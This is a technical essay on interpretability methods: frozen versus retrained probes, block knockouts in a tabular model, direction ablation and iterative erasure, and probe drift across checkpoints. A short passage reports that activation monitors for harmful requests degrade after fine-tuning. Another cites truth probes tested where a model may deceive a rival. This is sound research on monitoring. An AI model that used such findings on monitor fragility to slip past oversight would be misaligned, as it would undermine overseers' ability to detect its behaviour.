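A frozen probe can fail to read something that the rest of the network, with its 12 blocks and output stage, can still read. Any inference from the probe's failure to the network's therefore has to rest on some similarity between the two.

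This similarity may not hold in TabICLv2. The frozen probe applies weights fitted to the table before the knockout. The in-context blocks also have fixed weights, but they compare each query row with context rows that went through the same altered network. If the knockout moves all the rows together, the comparison may still work.

In the earlier offset example, $(2y+3, n)$, the frozen probe scored 0.5. A nearest-prototype classifier, which averages the context rows of each class and assigns a query row to the nearest average, would still be right every time with balanced classes. Its averages move to 5 and 1 along with the rows. More generally, suppose the knockout applies the same rotation $R$ and offset $c$ to every row. For a row $h$ and a class average $\mu$,

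$$\lVert (Rh + c) - (R\mu + c) \rVert = \lVert h - \mu \rVert,$$

so no prediction changes, however badly the frozen probe does.

Biloš and colleagues found that a nearest-prototype rule imitates TabICLv2 well. On the final vectors, the rule scores 0.854 and matches 92% of the model's predictions, but it scores only 0.735 on the vectors that enter the in-context blocks. Those blocks need not use this rule to process their input.

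Their attention tolerates some shared changes but not others. Leaving out normalisation and the model's rescaling of queries, the attention score between query row $q$ and context row $k$ is $h_q^\top B h_k$, where the matrix $B$ comes from the trained weights. After a rotation and an offset it becomes

$$(Rh_q + c)^\top B\,(Rh_k + c) = h_q^\top R^\top B R\, h_k + c^\top B R\, h_k + (\text{terms that do not depend on } k).$$

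Softmax turns the scores into weights over the context rows, and any term that is the same for every context row cancels. With an offset alone ($R$ is the identity), the only extra term left is $c^\top B h_k$, which makes every query row favour the same context rows. This may be harmless or serious, depending on $c$. A rotation leaves the first term unchanged only if $R^\top B R = B$. So the in-context blocks also depend on their input coordinates, but in different ways from the probe.

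A frozen probe can also be more sensitive than the network to the scale of the vectors. Suppose a probe separates two classes by whether a coordinate exceeds 3, and the classes sit at 2 and 4. If a knockout halves every vector, the classes move to 1 and 2, and the frozen probe always predicts the same class. Qu and colleagues' model normalises the vectors before each attention step, which almost completely cancels the halving for query rows. The cancellation is less exact for context rows, because the model first adds a label vector of the usual size to them.

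This label vector also supplies class information that does not pass through the column embedder. Biloš and colleagues shuffled the context labels on ten datasets, which lowered accuracy from 0.891 to 0.502. When they then replaced the activations at column block 2 with those from a run with correct labels, accuracy rose only to 0.538. They relate this result to the block's role as a bottleneck. The design that Qu and colleagues describe suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the shuffled labels still reached the in-context blocks because the model adds the labels again just before them. The in-context blocks apparently depend mainly on this second copy, which removing a column block leaves intact.

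Finally, the frozen probe may be unusually fragile. A row vector has 512 coordinates. If Biloš and colleagues hold out a fifth of the context rows, as their appendix describes, 21 of the 49 datasets leave fewer than 512 rows for fitting. Many sets of weights then classify the fitting rows perfectly, and the fitted probe may depend on coordinates that match the classes by chance. A shift in those coordinates would make the probe less accurate. The model's own weights come from training on about 35 million synthetic tables, so they are less likely to depend on chance patterns in a single table.

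### A frozen probe that outperforms the model

The frozen probe can also overestimate what the network can use. With column block 2 removed, the frozen probe at the output scores 0.704, the retrained probe 0.602 and the model 0.583.

Biloš and colleagues conclude from the retrained score of 0.602 that the final vectors no longer organise the classes linearly, even for a new probe. The frozen score contradicts this, because the frozen probe is itself a linear classifier and scores 0.704 on the same vectors. The best linear classifier must do at least as well, so the lower retrained score reflects how they fitted the new probe more than it reflects the vectors.

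One possible cause, again, is that a probe retrained on context rows relies on their copied labels, which query rows lack. The retrained probe may fall below the frozen one only at the output because the input probe comes before labels are added a second time. Biloš and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The fold procedure of Ye and colleagues, which *TabOmics* uses with ten folds, would test whether the negative gap is an artefact of the fitting rows. If a probe fitted with ten folds scored 0.704 or more after the knockout, the gap would probably be such an artefact. However, each fold has a slightly different context, and none has the full one. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* removes the mismatch more simply, by giving every row the label 0. But this also removes the labels that the in-context blocks normally use, so it is less suitable for finding out what the working model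 computes.

The 12-point advantage over the model can't come from copied labels if the scores are for query rows, as the paper's main text describes. If the test rows did carry their labels, the retrained probe should have scored much higher than 0.602. The final vectors therefore contain class information that the model's answer does not reflect.

The frozen probe can extract the information more easily than the model's output stage because the researchers fitted the probe to this particular table while the network was intact. After the damage, either the probe or the model can therefore succeed while the other fails.

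### What the raw table already contains

For column block 2, the claim that class information "survives" is based on the retrained probe's score of 0.752 at the input. This is well above the majority baseline of 0.499, but the probe may be using the table's own features rather than class structure that the model computed.

Biloš and colleagues report several scores for classifiers that use the raw table and no activations at all:

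| Classifier | Input | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Raw table | 0.749 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | Raw table | 0.764 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | Raw table | 0.772 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | Raw table | 0.776 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | Raw table | 0.828 |
| Retrained linear probe | Row vectors without column block 2 | 0.752 |
| Linear probe | Row vectors of the intact model | 0.812 |

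The retrained probe scores 0.752, about as well as copying the label of the most similar row in the raw table. XGBoost does better on the raw table than a linear probe does on the intact row vectors. The retrained probe's score is therefore no evidence that the altered vectors contain more information about the classes than the raw features do.

The model's own work may still have survived, because nearest neighbours and decision trees can learn boundaries that a linear classifier cannot. In one of the synthetic datasets, for example, the label depends on whether two features have the same sign, so no linear classifier on the raw features can do well. A linear probe that reaches 0.752 may do so partly because earlier blocks made such patterns linearly separable.

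The missing control is a linear probe on the raw features, with the same rows, penalty and seeds. If it scored 0.70, about 5 points of the retrained score would reflect something that the remaining blocks had made easier to read. If it scored 0.76, the average would give no evidence that any of the model's class structure survived. Biloš and colleagues ran ridge classifiers on raw tables in their corrupted-data tests, but they report only the change in accuracy.

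Even a gain over the raw features would need to be checked against the random-weights control. The row vectors have more coordinates than any table in the benchmark has features, and the extra coordinates alone could make the classes easier to separate.

The control also affects whether it makes sense to say that the information was there in the wrong "frame". That description fits if the model had computed class structure and the knockout moved it to other coordinates. But if the retrained probe mostly reads features that column block 2 had yet to process, the knockout has removed the block's contribution rather than moved class structure, and the in-context blocks have received unfinished input.

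### The model's own accuracy as a test

Biloš and colleagues have a good reply to the counterexample. The model's accuracy directly tests whether the network can still do the task, so the frozen probe, which is only one reader, isn't needed for that. Without column block 2, a retrained probe can read the classes linearly at 0.752, but the model scores 0.583. Without column block 0, the model still works, so the in-context blocks must be able to read its frame.

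Comparing the model with the retrained probe, and leaving the frozen probe out, does single out column block 2:

| Column block removed | Retrained probe at the input | Model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.864 | +5.2 |
| 0 | 0.787 | 0.836 | +4.9 |
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.849 | +4.3 |
| 2 | 0.752 | 0.583 | −16.9 |

In the intact model, the in-context blocks and output stage do about 5 points better than a linear probe on their input. They keep nearly all of this advantage when column block 0 or 1 is removed. When column block 2 is removed, they do 17 points worse than the probe, so they fail to use class information that a linear classifier can find. This is good evidence of a problem specific to column block 2, rather than just a harder classification task. The problem is also widespread, since column block 2 was the most damaging column block to remove on 45 of the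 49 datasets.

However, the reply replaces the argument from the frozen probe with one from the model's accuracy. If accuracy decides whether the in-context blocks can read their input, a failed frozen probe adds little evidence that they cannot. It shows that the vectors have changed in a way that matters to the probe, but removing column block 0 also changes them in such a way, and that change hardly affects the model.

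The model's accuracy also can't show why the network fails. The knockout might have changed the coordinates, or it might have added variation that a retrained probe can ignore but attention can't. In the earlier example of $(2y, 50n)$, both linear probes still score 1. But a nearest-prototype classifier with 20 context rows per class would do little better than chance, because random imbalances in $n$ would typically move each class average by about 11 units in the second coordinate, while the classes are only 4 units apart in the first. If a knockout did this and also shifted the first coordinate, the frozen probe would fail because of the shift and the model might fail because of the noise. The scores would then follow the same pattern as for an unreadable frame.

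The small drop without column block 0 also doesn't show that the model never needed what the block contributes. Jiang likewise argues that if a refitted probe recovers the quantity after a single direction is removed, neither a large drop nor a near-zero one shows whether the model needed it.

The regression version of TabICLv2 is a reason for caution about the block's supposed role. Its column embedder has the same three-block design, but removing any one block only lowers the mean $R^2$ from 0.805 to between 0.71 and 0.78. So even if column block 2 sets up a frame that the classification model can't do without, the corresponding block in the regression model apparently does not. Qu and colleagues trained the two versions separately, with different target representations, so the classification model's dependence on this block probably comes from training rather than from the block's place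 in the architecture.

Scores for individual datasets would test the premise much better than the averages, which provide only three pairs of frozen-probe and model losses, one of them a clear exception. With 49 datasets, the three column-block removals would provide 147 pairs. If the two losses rose and fell together within each removal, the frozen probe would be a useful, though imperfect, stand-in for the later blocks.

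Researchers could test the frame itself by fitting a simple map from the altered vectors back to the usual ones and running the in-context blocks on the result. This looks feasible in models of this kind, since Cannistraci and Vogt replaced up to about 94% of the blocks with a linear map while preserving performance (*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*).

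## Removing a direction instead of a block

A block knockout removes a computation. The researcher deletes whatever the block would have added to the stream, without having to know what it encodes. To find out whether a model needs a particular quantity, such as the class of a table row, researchers often try to delete the quantity itself. They fit a linear probe for it, take the probe's weight vector, and remove the part of the activations that lies along that vector. If $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, the altered activations are

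$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat w = (1, 0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $\hat w$ gives $h' = (0, 4)$. The researcher does this at one layer, and the later blocks continue from $h'$ with their usual weights. This removes the component regardless of which earlier blocks wrote it, and leaves every block in place.

Removing a direction from a model's activations is called direction ablation. Researchers usually conclude from a large drop in accuracy that the model needs the quantity the direction represents, and from a near-zero drop that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the quantity is usually still in the activations after the ablation.

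### Refitting the probe after the cut

Jiang trained models on three tasks that require a label at every position of a sequence. In the parity task, the sequence consists of zeros and ones, and the label is whether the number of ones so far is odd. In permutation composition, each symbol rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the label is the overall rearrangement so far, which is one of six possibilities. In the bracket task, the label is the number of brackets still open, capped at 10, which gives 11 classes.

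Most of the models are small, with four layers and 128 dimensions. They cover five architectures: a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). With three tasks and four random seeds, that makes 60 trained models. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained versions of Mamba and Pythia with 130 to 410 million parameters.

After removing one direction, a retrained probe scored within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 models. In the transformer's first layer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal, and in Mamba's last layer on parity it went from 0.987 to 0.988. The two exceptions were both Mamba models trained on parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy.

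For bracket depth, removing one direction would be a weak test on its own, because a probe for 11 classes can use 10 independent directions. But the retrained probe also recovered when Jiang removed all the directions the original probe used.

A frozen probe can't detect this problem. After the cut, $h' \cdot \hat w = 0$ for every input, so the original two-class probe gives every input the same score and fails whether or not $h'$ still encodes the label.

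The model's own accuracy is also misleading. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction lowered the small models' accuracy by close to a third, although the retrained probe lost nothing. On parity, removing the direction reduced the pretrained Mamba's advantage over guessing by only 0.02%. Taken at face value, this would mean a model trained to output parity doesn't need to represent parity.

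### A label written twice

Jiang explains both patterns with a two-coordinate example. Let the activations be $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is the label, and suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe is now useless, but a retrained one reads $y$ from the second coordinate. The model fails if its later blocks read the first coordinate, but works as before if they read the second. The label is present in both cases, so the drop in performance depends on which copy the model uses.

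The example depends on the probe ignoring one copy. A probe with the usual penalty on squared weights would instead divide its weight equally between the copies, since that gives the smallest penalty for a given score. Its direction would be $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and removing it would leave $(0, 0)$.

Copies of different sizes make the example work with a penalised probe. Let $h = (y, 10y)$, and suppose that the researcher standardises the coordinates before fitting, as Jiang does. Both coordinates then look the same, and the probe weights them equally. Converting the weights back to the original scale divides the second one by 10, so $\hat w = (10, 1)/\sqrt{101}$. The cut leaves

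$$h' \approx (-0.98y,\ 9.80y),$$

from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. The cut has removed little because the direction points mostly along the coordinate that varies least.

Jiang checks for this problem by comparing the variance of the activations along the probe's direction with their variance along random directions. In most cases the variance is tens of times larger along the probe's direction. For the pretrained Mamba on parity the ratio averages 1.0, so the 0.02% drop shows very little about what the model uses.

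A different single cut would have erased the label in this example. The average activations of the two classes are $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, -10)$, and cutting along the line between them leaves $(0, 0)$. *LEACE* (2023) proves a general version of this result. No linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. With two classes, removing the direction of the difference between the means makes them equal, so one cut is enough. Removing the probe's direction does so only if the two directions coincide. (Equal means don't rule out every linear signal, since a linear score can still rank examples better than chance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.)

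So the title of *Refit the Probe*, which says that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test, is broader than its evidence. The refits are evidence against cutting a probe's direction, which is the common practice. The criticism applies less directly to *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which tests necessity in a language model by cutting the difference between two means. But it estimates that direction from 50 examples, and the directions from two halves of the data have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so a cut based on either half is unlikely to make the means exactly equal on new examples.

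Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, raise a different objection to judging erasure by what a new reader can learn. The aim is to explain the existing model, so what matters is whether it already uses a property, not whether it could be fine-tuned to do so. If a model's performance collapses when the first copy of $y$ is removed, but not when random directions are removed, this is evidence that the model relies on that copy. But it doesn't show that the model can't do the task without $y$, because the model was never trained to do so.

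Canby and colleagues check their interventions by applying separately trained probes, unchanged, to the altered activations. This avoids testing the removal of a direction with the same probe that defined it. But in the $(y, 10y)$ example, a second probe trained the same way would find the same direction and also fail, so the label would wrongly appear to be gone. Detecting the remaining label would require retraining a probe on the altered activations.

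### The same probe result after a block knockout

When a retrained probe succeeds after a block knockout, Biloš and colleagues conclude that class information survives in the model, whereas Jiang counts the same result as a failed experiment.

The interpretations differ because the interventions have different aims. Removing a direction is meant to make a quantity unavailable, and retraining the probe tests whether it did. A block knockout is only meant to stop the block from contributing, so its success doesn't depend on what the probes find afterwards.

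| | Cutting a probe's direction | Knocking out a block |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher removes | One component of the stream | Everything one block adds |
| Frozen two-class probe | Fails by construction | May fail or succeed |
| Retrained probe succeeds | The cut did not remove the quantity | The quantity is readable without the block |
| Retrained probe fails | The quantity is no longer linearly readable | The same |

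Block knockouts can have the same problem as the duplicated label, because a table's raw features can act as a second copy of the class that bypasses the missing block.

A block knockout also can't show that a model needs the class information if a new probe can still decode it. TabICLv2 fails without the last block of its column embedder, so it needs something that block does, but this doesn't tell us what would happen if the class information were unavailable.

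### Cutting until no linear probe succeeds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already observed that removing one classifier's directions is not enough, because a new classifier can often recover the property from what remains. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats the cut:

1. Fit a linear classifier for the quantity and delete the directions it uses.
2. Fit a new classifier to the remaining activations and delete its directions.
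3. Stop when a new classifier does no better than the majority baseline.

Each classifier sees only what the earlier cuts left, so its directions are perpendicular to all the previous ones. For a two-class label, $m$ rounds therefore amount to a single deletion,

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (h \cdot \hat w_i)\,\hat w_i,$$

which the researcher can apply while the model runs. The refit that a single cut lacks is part of the procedure, which continues until the refit fails.

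The iterative method can also remove more than necessary. On $(y, 10y)$, it needs two rounds and deletes the whole space, whereas removing the difference between the means takes one round and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. *Null It Out* used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) protected comparably well against linear classifiers by removing only the difference between the means, and disturbed the remaining space less. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also found that the iterative method makes random changes to activations while removing the target.

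### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this kind of erasure as a way to test what a model needs. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

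Deleting many directions can harm a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues repeated each test, removing the same number of random directions instead. The accuracies are in percent.

| Property erased | Directions deleted | Word accuracy | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
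| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Erasing dependencies caused the largest drop, 87 points, but deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random caused a drop of 82. The larger drop is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses dependencies. The evidence that it uses part of speech is much better, since erasing the 12 classes lowered performance by 28 points more than deleting random dimensions did. A linear probe on the last layer could also identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against a baseline of 59%, but erasing this property did no harm, so word prediction doesn't seem to depend on it.

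A second control tests whether the erasure removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output stage. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97.3%. For dependencies it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had removed more than the dependency labels. Some loss of other information is hard to avoid. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe gives weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour the target concept.

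Erasing a property at one layer also doesn't keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. After erasure in the second half of the network, the gap was 17 to 46 points. The later blocks could apparently recover a linearly readable form of the property, either from a nonlinear encoding or from other information in the residual stream.

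### What the erasure costs the models

Jiang applied iterative nullspace projection to the sequence models at the layer where the label first becomes almost fully readable. The table shows what percentage of its advantage over guessing each model lost, averaged over four seeds. The figures in brackets show the loss from deleting a random subspace of the same dimension.

| Model | Parity | Permutation composition | Bracket depth |
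|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5 (0.1) | 96.8 (3.9) | 93.2 (58.6) |
| Mamba | 46.4 (0.0) | 97.4 (1.0) | 69.9 (30.7) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2 (0.0) | 98.1 (2.1) | 85.0 (35.4) |

The change is even greater in the pretrained models. On parity, Pythia-160M had lost 3.6% and Mamba-130M 0.02% when one direction was removed. With the larger deletion, they lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their advantage over guessing, while removing random subspaces of equal dimension reduced it by less than 0.03. Jiang concludes that representations that had seemed to have no effect account for most of the models' performance on the task.

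On parity and permutation composition, though, a large loss in the small models is close to guaranteed. Jiang applied the erasure at their last layer, which is normally followed only by a normalisation step and a linear output layer. If no linear classifier can recover the label from the stream, a linear output layer usually can't either. These losses confirm that the erasure worked, but they show little about how the models compute the answer.

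Bracket depth is a more informative case, because the label becomes readable earlier and other blocks still have to process it. However, erasing depth completely takes most of a layer's 128 dimensions, and the transformer loses 58.6% even when that many random directions are deleted. Deleting a smaller subspace gives a loss of 87.8%, compared with 1.0% for the random control, but leaves some linear traces of depth. It may also remove information about the brackets themselves, which later blocks could have used to count the depth again. Restoring the true depth, as in amnesic probing, would help test this.

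A random subspace of the right dimension is also an imperfect match. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that $k$ random directions out of $d$ carry only about $k/d$ of the stream's squared length, while a learned subspace may carry far more. Removing a learned subspace could therefore harm the model because that part of the stream is heavily used, whatever it encodes. For single cuts, Jiang also tried random directions with about the same variance as the probe's, and removing them took away at most 0.004 of the models' advantage. But Jiang matched the random subspaces only in dimension.

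In the pretrained models, the procedure did not always bring the probe down to chance within the limit of 256 directions, a third of the stream's width. Losses of 0.71 and 0.89 show that the deleted subspaces matter a great deal, but they don't measure how the models would perform with no linear information about parity.

Results also vary widely between seeds. Mamba's average loss of 46.4% on parity has a standard deviation of 39.6 points, and one seed still solved the task after full linear erasure. Some of the spread in the single-direction results comes from the choice of layer. On bracket depth, several layers have perfect probe scores, so the "best" one depends on how the software breaks ties. In the four-layer Mamba, the software chose the third layer for two seeds, where removing the direction caused a 12 to 14% loss, and the fourth layer for the other two, where it caused none.

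Linear erasure can leave a nonlinear code intact, which may be why the Mamba seed kept solving parity. After *Null It Out* linearly erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying it fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Even the normalisation before an output layer could be enough to recover a label. Suppose one class has activations $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ equally often, and the other has $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Both means are $(1, 0)$, so a linear probe learns nothing. Dividing each vector by its length turns the first coordinate into 0.71 for one class and 0.32 for the other, and a linear output layer can then separate them. A model could therefore solve the task after a complete linear erasure, though it is unclear whether this happened in the Mamba seed.

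### Probing and cutting the same activations

A probe's direction is meaningful only in the activations it was fitted to. Jiang therefore requires the probe and the cut to use the same tensor, or array of activations at a given point in the network. This is easy to get wrong with Pythia, because the software's standard output gives the stream between blocks except in its last entry, which comes after the final normalisation. Normalisation usually rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor, so a direction fitted after it can differ from the corresponding direction before it.

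An earlier version of *Refit the Probe* made this mistake in a comparison that Jiang now says mixed two tensors and can't be repaired by restating it. On a task that counts open brackets in Python code, deleting the probe's main direction at Pythia's last layer lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, and deleting the direction of greatest variance lowered it by 58.7 points. The difference looked like evidence that the model relies on a much wider subspace than the probe does.

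The revised experiments read and write the stream right after each block. Mamba keeps a block's output $o$ separate from the earlier stream $r$, so the software must replace $o$ with $h' - r$ to set the stream to $h'$.

This correction reversed one conclusion about the pretrained Mamba, that it had no fragile layer. In the earlier version, cutting the probe's direction did not lower performance on bracket depth by more than 5 points at any layer. With matching tensors, the cut after block 19 (counting from 0) removes 46% of the advantage over guessing, more than a cut at any layer of Pythia-160M. The probe is most accurate (99.0%) after block 23, the last one, but cutting its direction there removes only 0.7% of the advantage.

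## The same two probes when training changes the model

Researchers also compare frozen and retrained probes when they train a model further instead of removing a block. They take a probe trained on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) and test it on a later checkpoint, first unchanged and then after retraining it on that checkpoint.

Comparing checkpoints avoids two problems with knockouts. The later checkpoint is a working model, so its activations are the ones it produces in normal use. Training has also adjusted the later blocks along with the earlier ones, so a failed frozen probe gives little reason to think the network can't use its own activations. But training can change every block's weights at once, and the probe scores don't show which change was responsible.

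Frozen probes often perform worse after fine-tuning, even when retrained ones do well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two language models to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data, then applied them to updated versions of the models. After fine-tuning, the frozen probe lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 43 to 54% of tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, it lost that much in only about 2% of tests. In 42 cases Duan also retrained the probe, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

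### A binding task during reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha follow a model's ability to keep track of which obligation belongs to which entity. Each prompt pairs $K$ entities with one-word obligations, adds some distracting text, and asks for one entity's obligation. The pairs are random, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt. The probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the question and predicts the correct obligation. Its baseline is $1/K$, the chance of guessing correctly from the list. *Legible Failures* (2026), the earlier study on which this task is based, found that probes beat the baseline by 0.196 on average on trials the models got wrong.

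Ravulapalli and Chadha then probed checkpoints of a language model taken during reinforcement learning on code. The score of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

Under the accounting identity, 7.2 points of the frozen probe's 15-point drop would count as "lost" and the other 7.8 as "moved". Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against this division and conclude only that the frozen probe became less compatible with later checkpoints.

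Training can also make information easier for a probe to read. When the developers of OLMo 2 fine-tuned it on example conversations, a probe's accuracy on the same task rose from 0.787 to 0.953. A retrained score therefore combines gains and losses, and a drop of 7.2 points could result from larger changes in both directions.

The "moved" part need not be a rotation either. Shire and Kim used only the mean and spread of their frozen probe's scores to predict the change in its false alarms, and they were within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 registered tests. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), undoing a rotation corrected only about half of a probe's drift. Even the large rotations that Tsatsos measured barely changed the frozen probe's score.

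The retrained probe may also have learned something different from the frozen one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example, though it varies the prompt instead of the checkpoint. It fitted probes for truth on trials where the model deals with an ally and tested them on trials with a rival, whom the model may deceive. Under one prompt, the frozen and refitted probes both scored 1.000 on the ally trials used for validation. On the rival trials, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Both probes were applied to the same activations, so the difference came from the probes.

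Even the 7.2-point drop is uncertain. Ravulapalli and Chadha also report, in the same paper, that a refitted probe shows no trend over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while the model's own accuracy with ten pairs falls from 0.590 to 0.510. The two probe results are probably separate measurements, because the $p$-values for the scores above imply seven checkpoints and the paper lists five for the run without a trend. The released files don't include the raw data needed to check this.

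### A wrong answer with complete information in the scores

If a probe finds the right answer on a trial that the model gets wrong, it is tempting to conclude that the model's output stage discarded the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why this doesn't follow. Let $Z$ be the correct obligation, $R$ the final state at the last token, $S$ the scores (logits) that the model gives the candidates, and $\hat Z$ the candidate with the highest score. The model computes $S$ from $R$, and $\hat Z$ depends only on $S$, so by the data processing inequality

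$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z).$$

The difference $H(Z \mid R) - H(Z \mid S)$ is the information about $Z$ that the state contains and the scores lack. Comparing a probe on $S$ with the model's answer $\hat Z$ doesn't measure this difference, because it also includes the information lost in reducing the scores to a single choice.

In their counterexample, $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the state is $R = Z$, and the scores are $S = (0, Z - 2)$:

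| $Z$ | State | Scores for 0 and 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, −2 | 0 (correct) |
| 1 | 1 | 0, −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model always answers 0, and a probe on the state gives the correct answer whenever the model is wrong. The second score is −2 or −1 depending on $Z$, so the scores also determine the correct answer exactly. $H(Z \mid R)$ and $H(Z \mid S)$ are both zero, while $H(Z \mid \hat Z)$ is 1 bit. Adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every error.

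As with knockouts, the inequality gives no guarantee between checkpoints, so training can raise or lower $H(Z \mid R)$.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to measure the gap between state and scores in Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, by fitting one decoder to each. On 193 errors of the fully trained model, the decoders' log losses differed by only 0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162). This is weak evidence that nothing was lost between state and scores, because both decoders performed close to chance. The state decoder was right on 14.0% of these errors and the score decoder on 18.1%, while random guessing among the six listed obligations would be right 16.7% of the time. In another set of trials, a probe was right on 225 of the fully trained model's 272 errors. The decoders probably failed to generalise, since they had only 20 training examples per class and faced a new prompt wording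 at test time.

Fitted decoders can be far from ideal. At an early checkpoint, the score decoder's log loss was 1.811 lower than the state decoder's, although an ideal decoder of the state could never do worse than a decoder of the scores.

### Text positions and the answer position

Laubrock compared probes with the models' answers in six base language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The models read German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one.

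Laubrock scored both probes and answers by

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}),$$

which is 0 at chance, 1 at an AUROC of 0.76, and negative if the classes are in the wrong order. For the answers, the AUROC comes from the difference between the log probabilities of "AI" and "human". The measure would therefore rate the model in the counterexample above as perfect, because its scores are in the right order and only the threshold is wrong.

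The probes did well, with median $d'$ values of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries. Many of the models' answers were near chance or below it, and post-training lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average. Where $d'$ was negative, which a misplaced threshold can't explain, properties typical of AI texts moved the answer towards "human".

To find out whether post-training had changed the representation, Laubrock fitted probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other. Laubrock standardised each version's activations separately. This partly refits the probe by correcting for shifts and rescalings of individual coordinates, so a failure points to a change in the direction that separates the classes.

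At the tokens of the text itself, the transferred probe's $d'$ was at most 0.15 below that of a probe fitted on the same version, averaged across models. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the gap grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Post-training had reorganised this position in general. Newly fitted probes could still detect authorship there, but in four of the six families their $d'$ was lower after post-training on at least one set of texts, by up to 0.90.

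The evidence that the text positions stayed the same is weaker than it looks. Most probes for summaries and newspaper segments had the highest score the test allows, so changes could have gone undetected. The chats are more informative, and the largest gap there in any model was 0.16. But a classifier that only counts words reached a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the median probe. The probes may therefore be stable partly because they reflect the words of the text, which post-training can't change.

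Much of the change seems to happen during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Most of the changes in answers that Laubrock could follow stage by stage occurred then, as did the largest change in the binding probe's accuracy in OLMo 2. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction of a different probe in Olmo models also changed mostly at this stage. The direction's cosine similarity between the base model and the later stages was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, compared with at least 0.998 among the later stages.

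### Exchanging blocks and activations between checkpoints

Laubrock located the change using model stitching, in which the lower blocks come from one checkpoint and the rest from another. The table shows the answers' $d'$ on textbook summaries, with the number of lower blocks (out of 32) in brackets.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base blocks below, fine-tuned above | Fine-tuned blocks below, base above |
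|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8) | −0.50 (8) |
| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16) | −0.48 (6) |

In each case, the source of the lower blocks determined whether the combined model's judgments were closer to those of the base or the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the last steps before the answer. But stitching also brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the upper blocks process activations from a model they weren't trained with. This may be why some combinations, including both Apertus ones, fall outside the range of the two originals. On a factual judgment that fine-tuning had barely changed, the combined models stayed within 0.08 of the originals, but those answers were well above chance, where small disturbances matter less.

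Activation patching is more selective because it can target chosen tokens. Laubrock ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and, after a given block, replaced one model's activations with the other's at those tokens only. After block 16, swapping the activations of the text had almost no effect on either model's judgments. Swapping the activations of the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred the whole difference between the models. The fine-tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42.

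By block 16, though, the question tokens have already taken in information from the recipient's own text activations. Patching at blocks 2 to 12 showed that the text carried 22 to 46% of the difference into the base model in Apertus. In OLMo 2, the text carried none of the difference at any depth.

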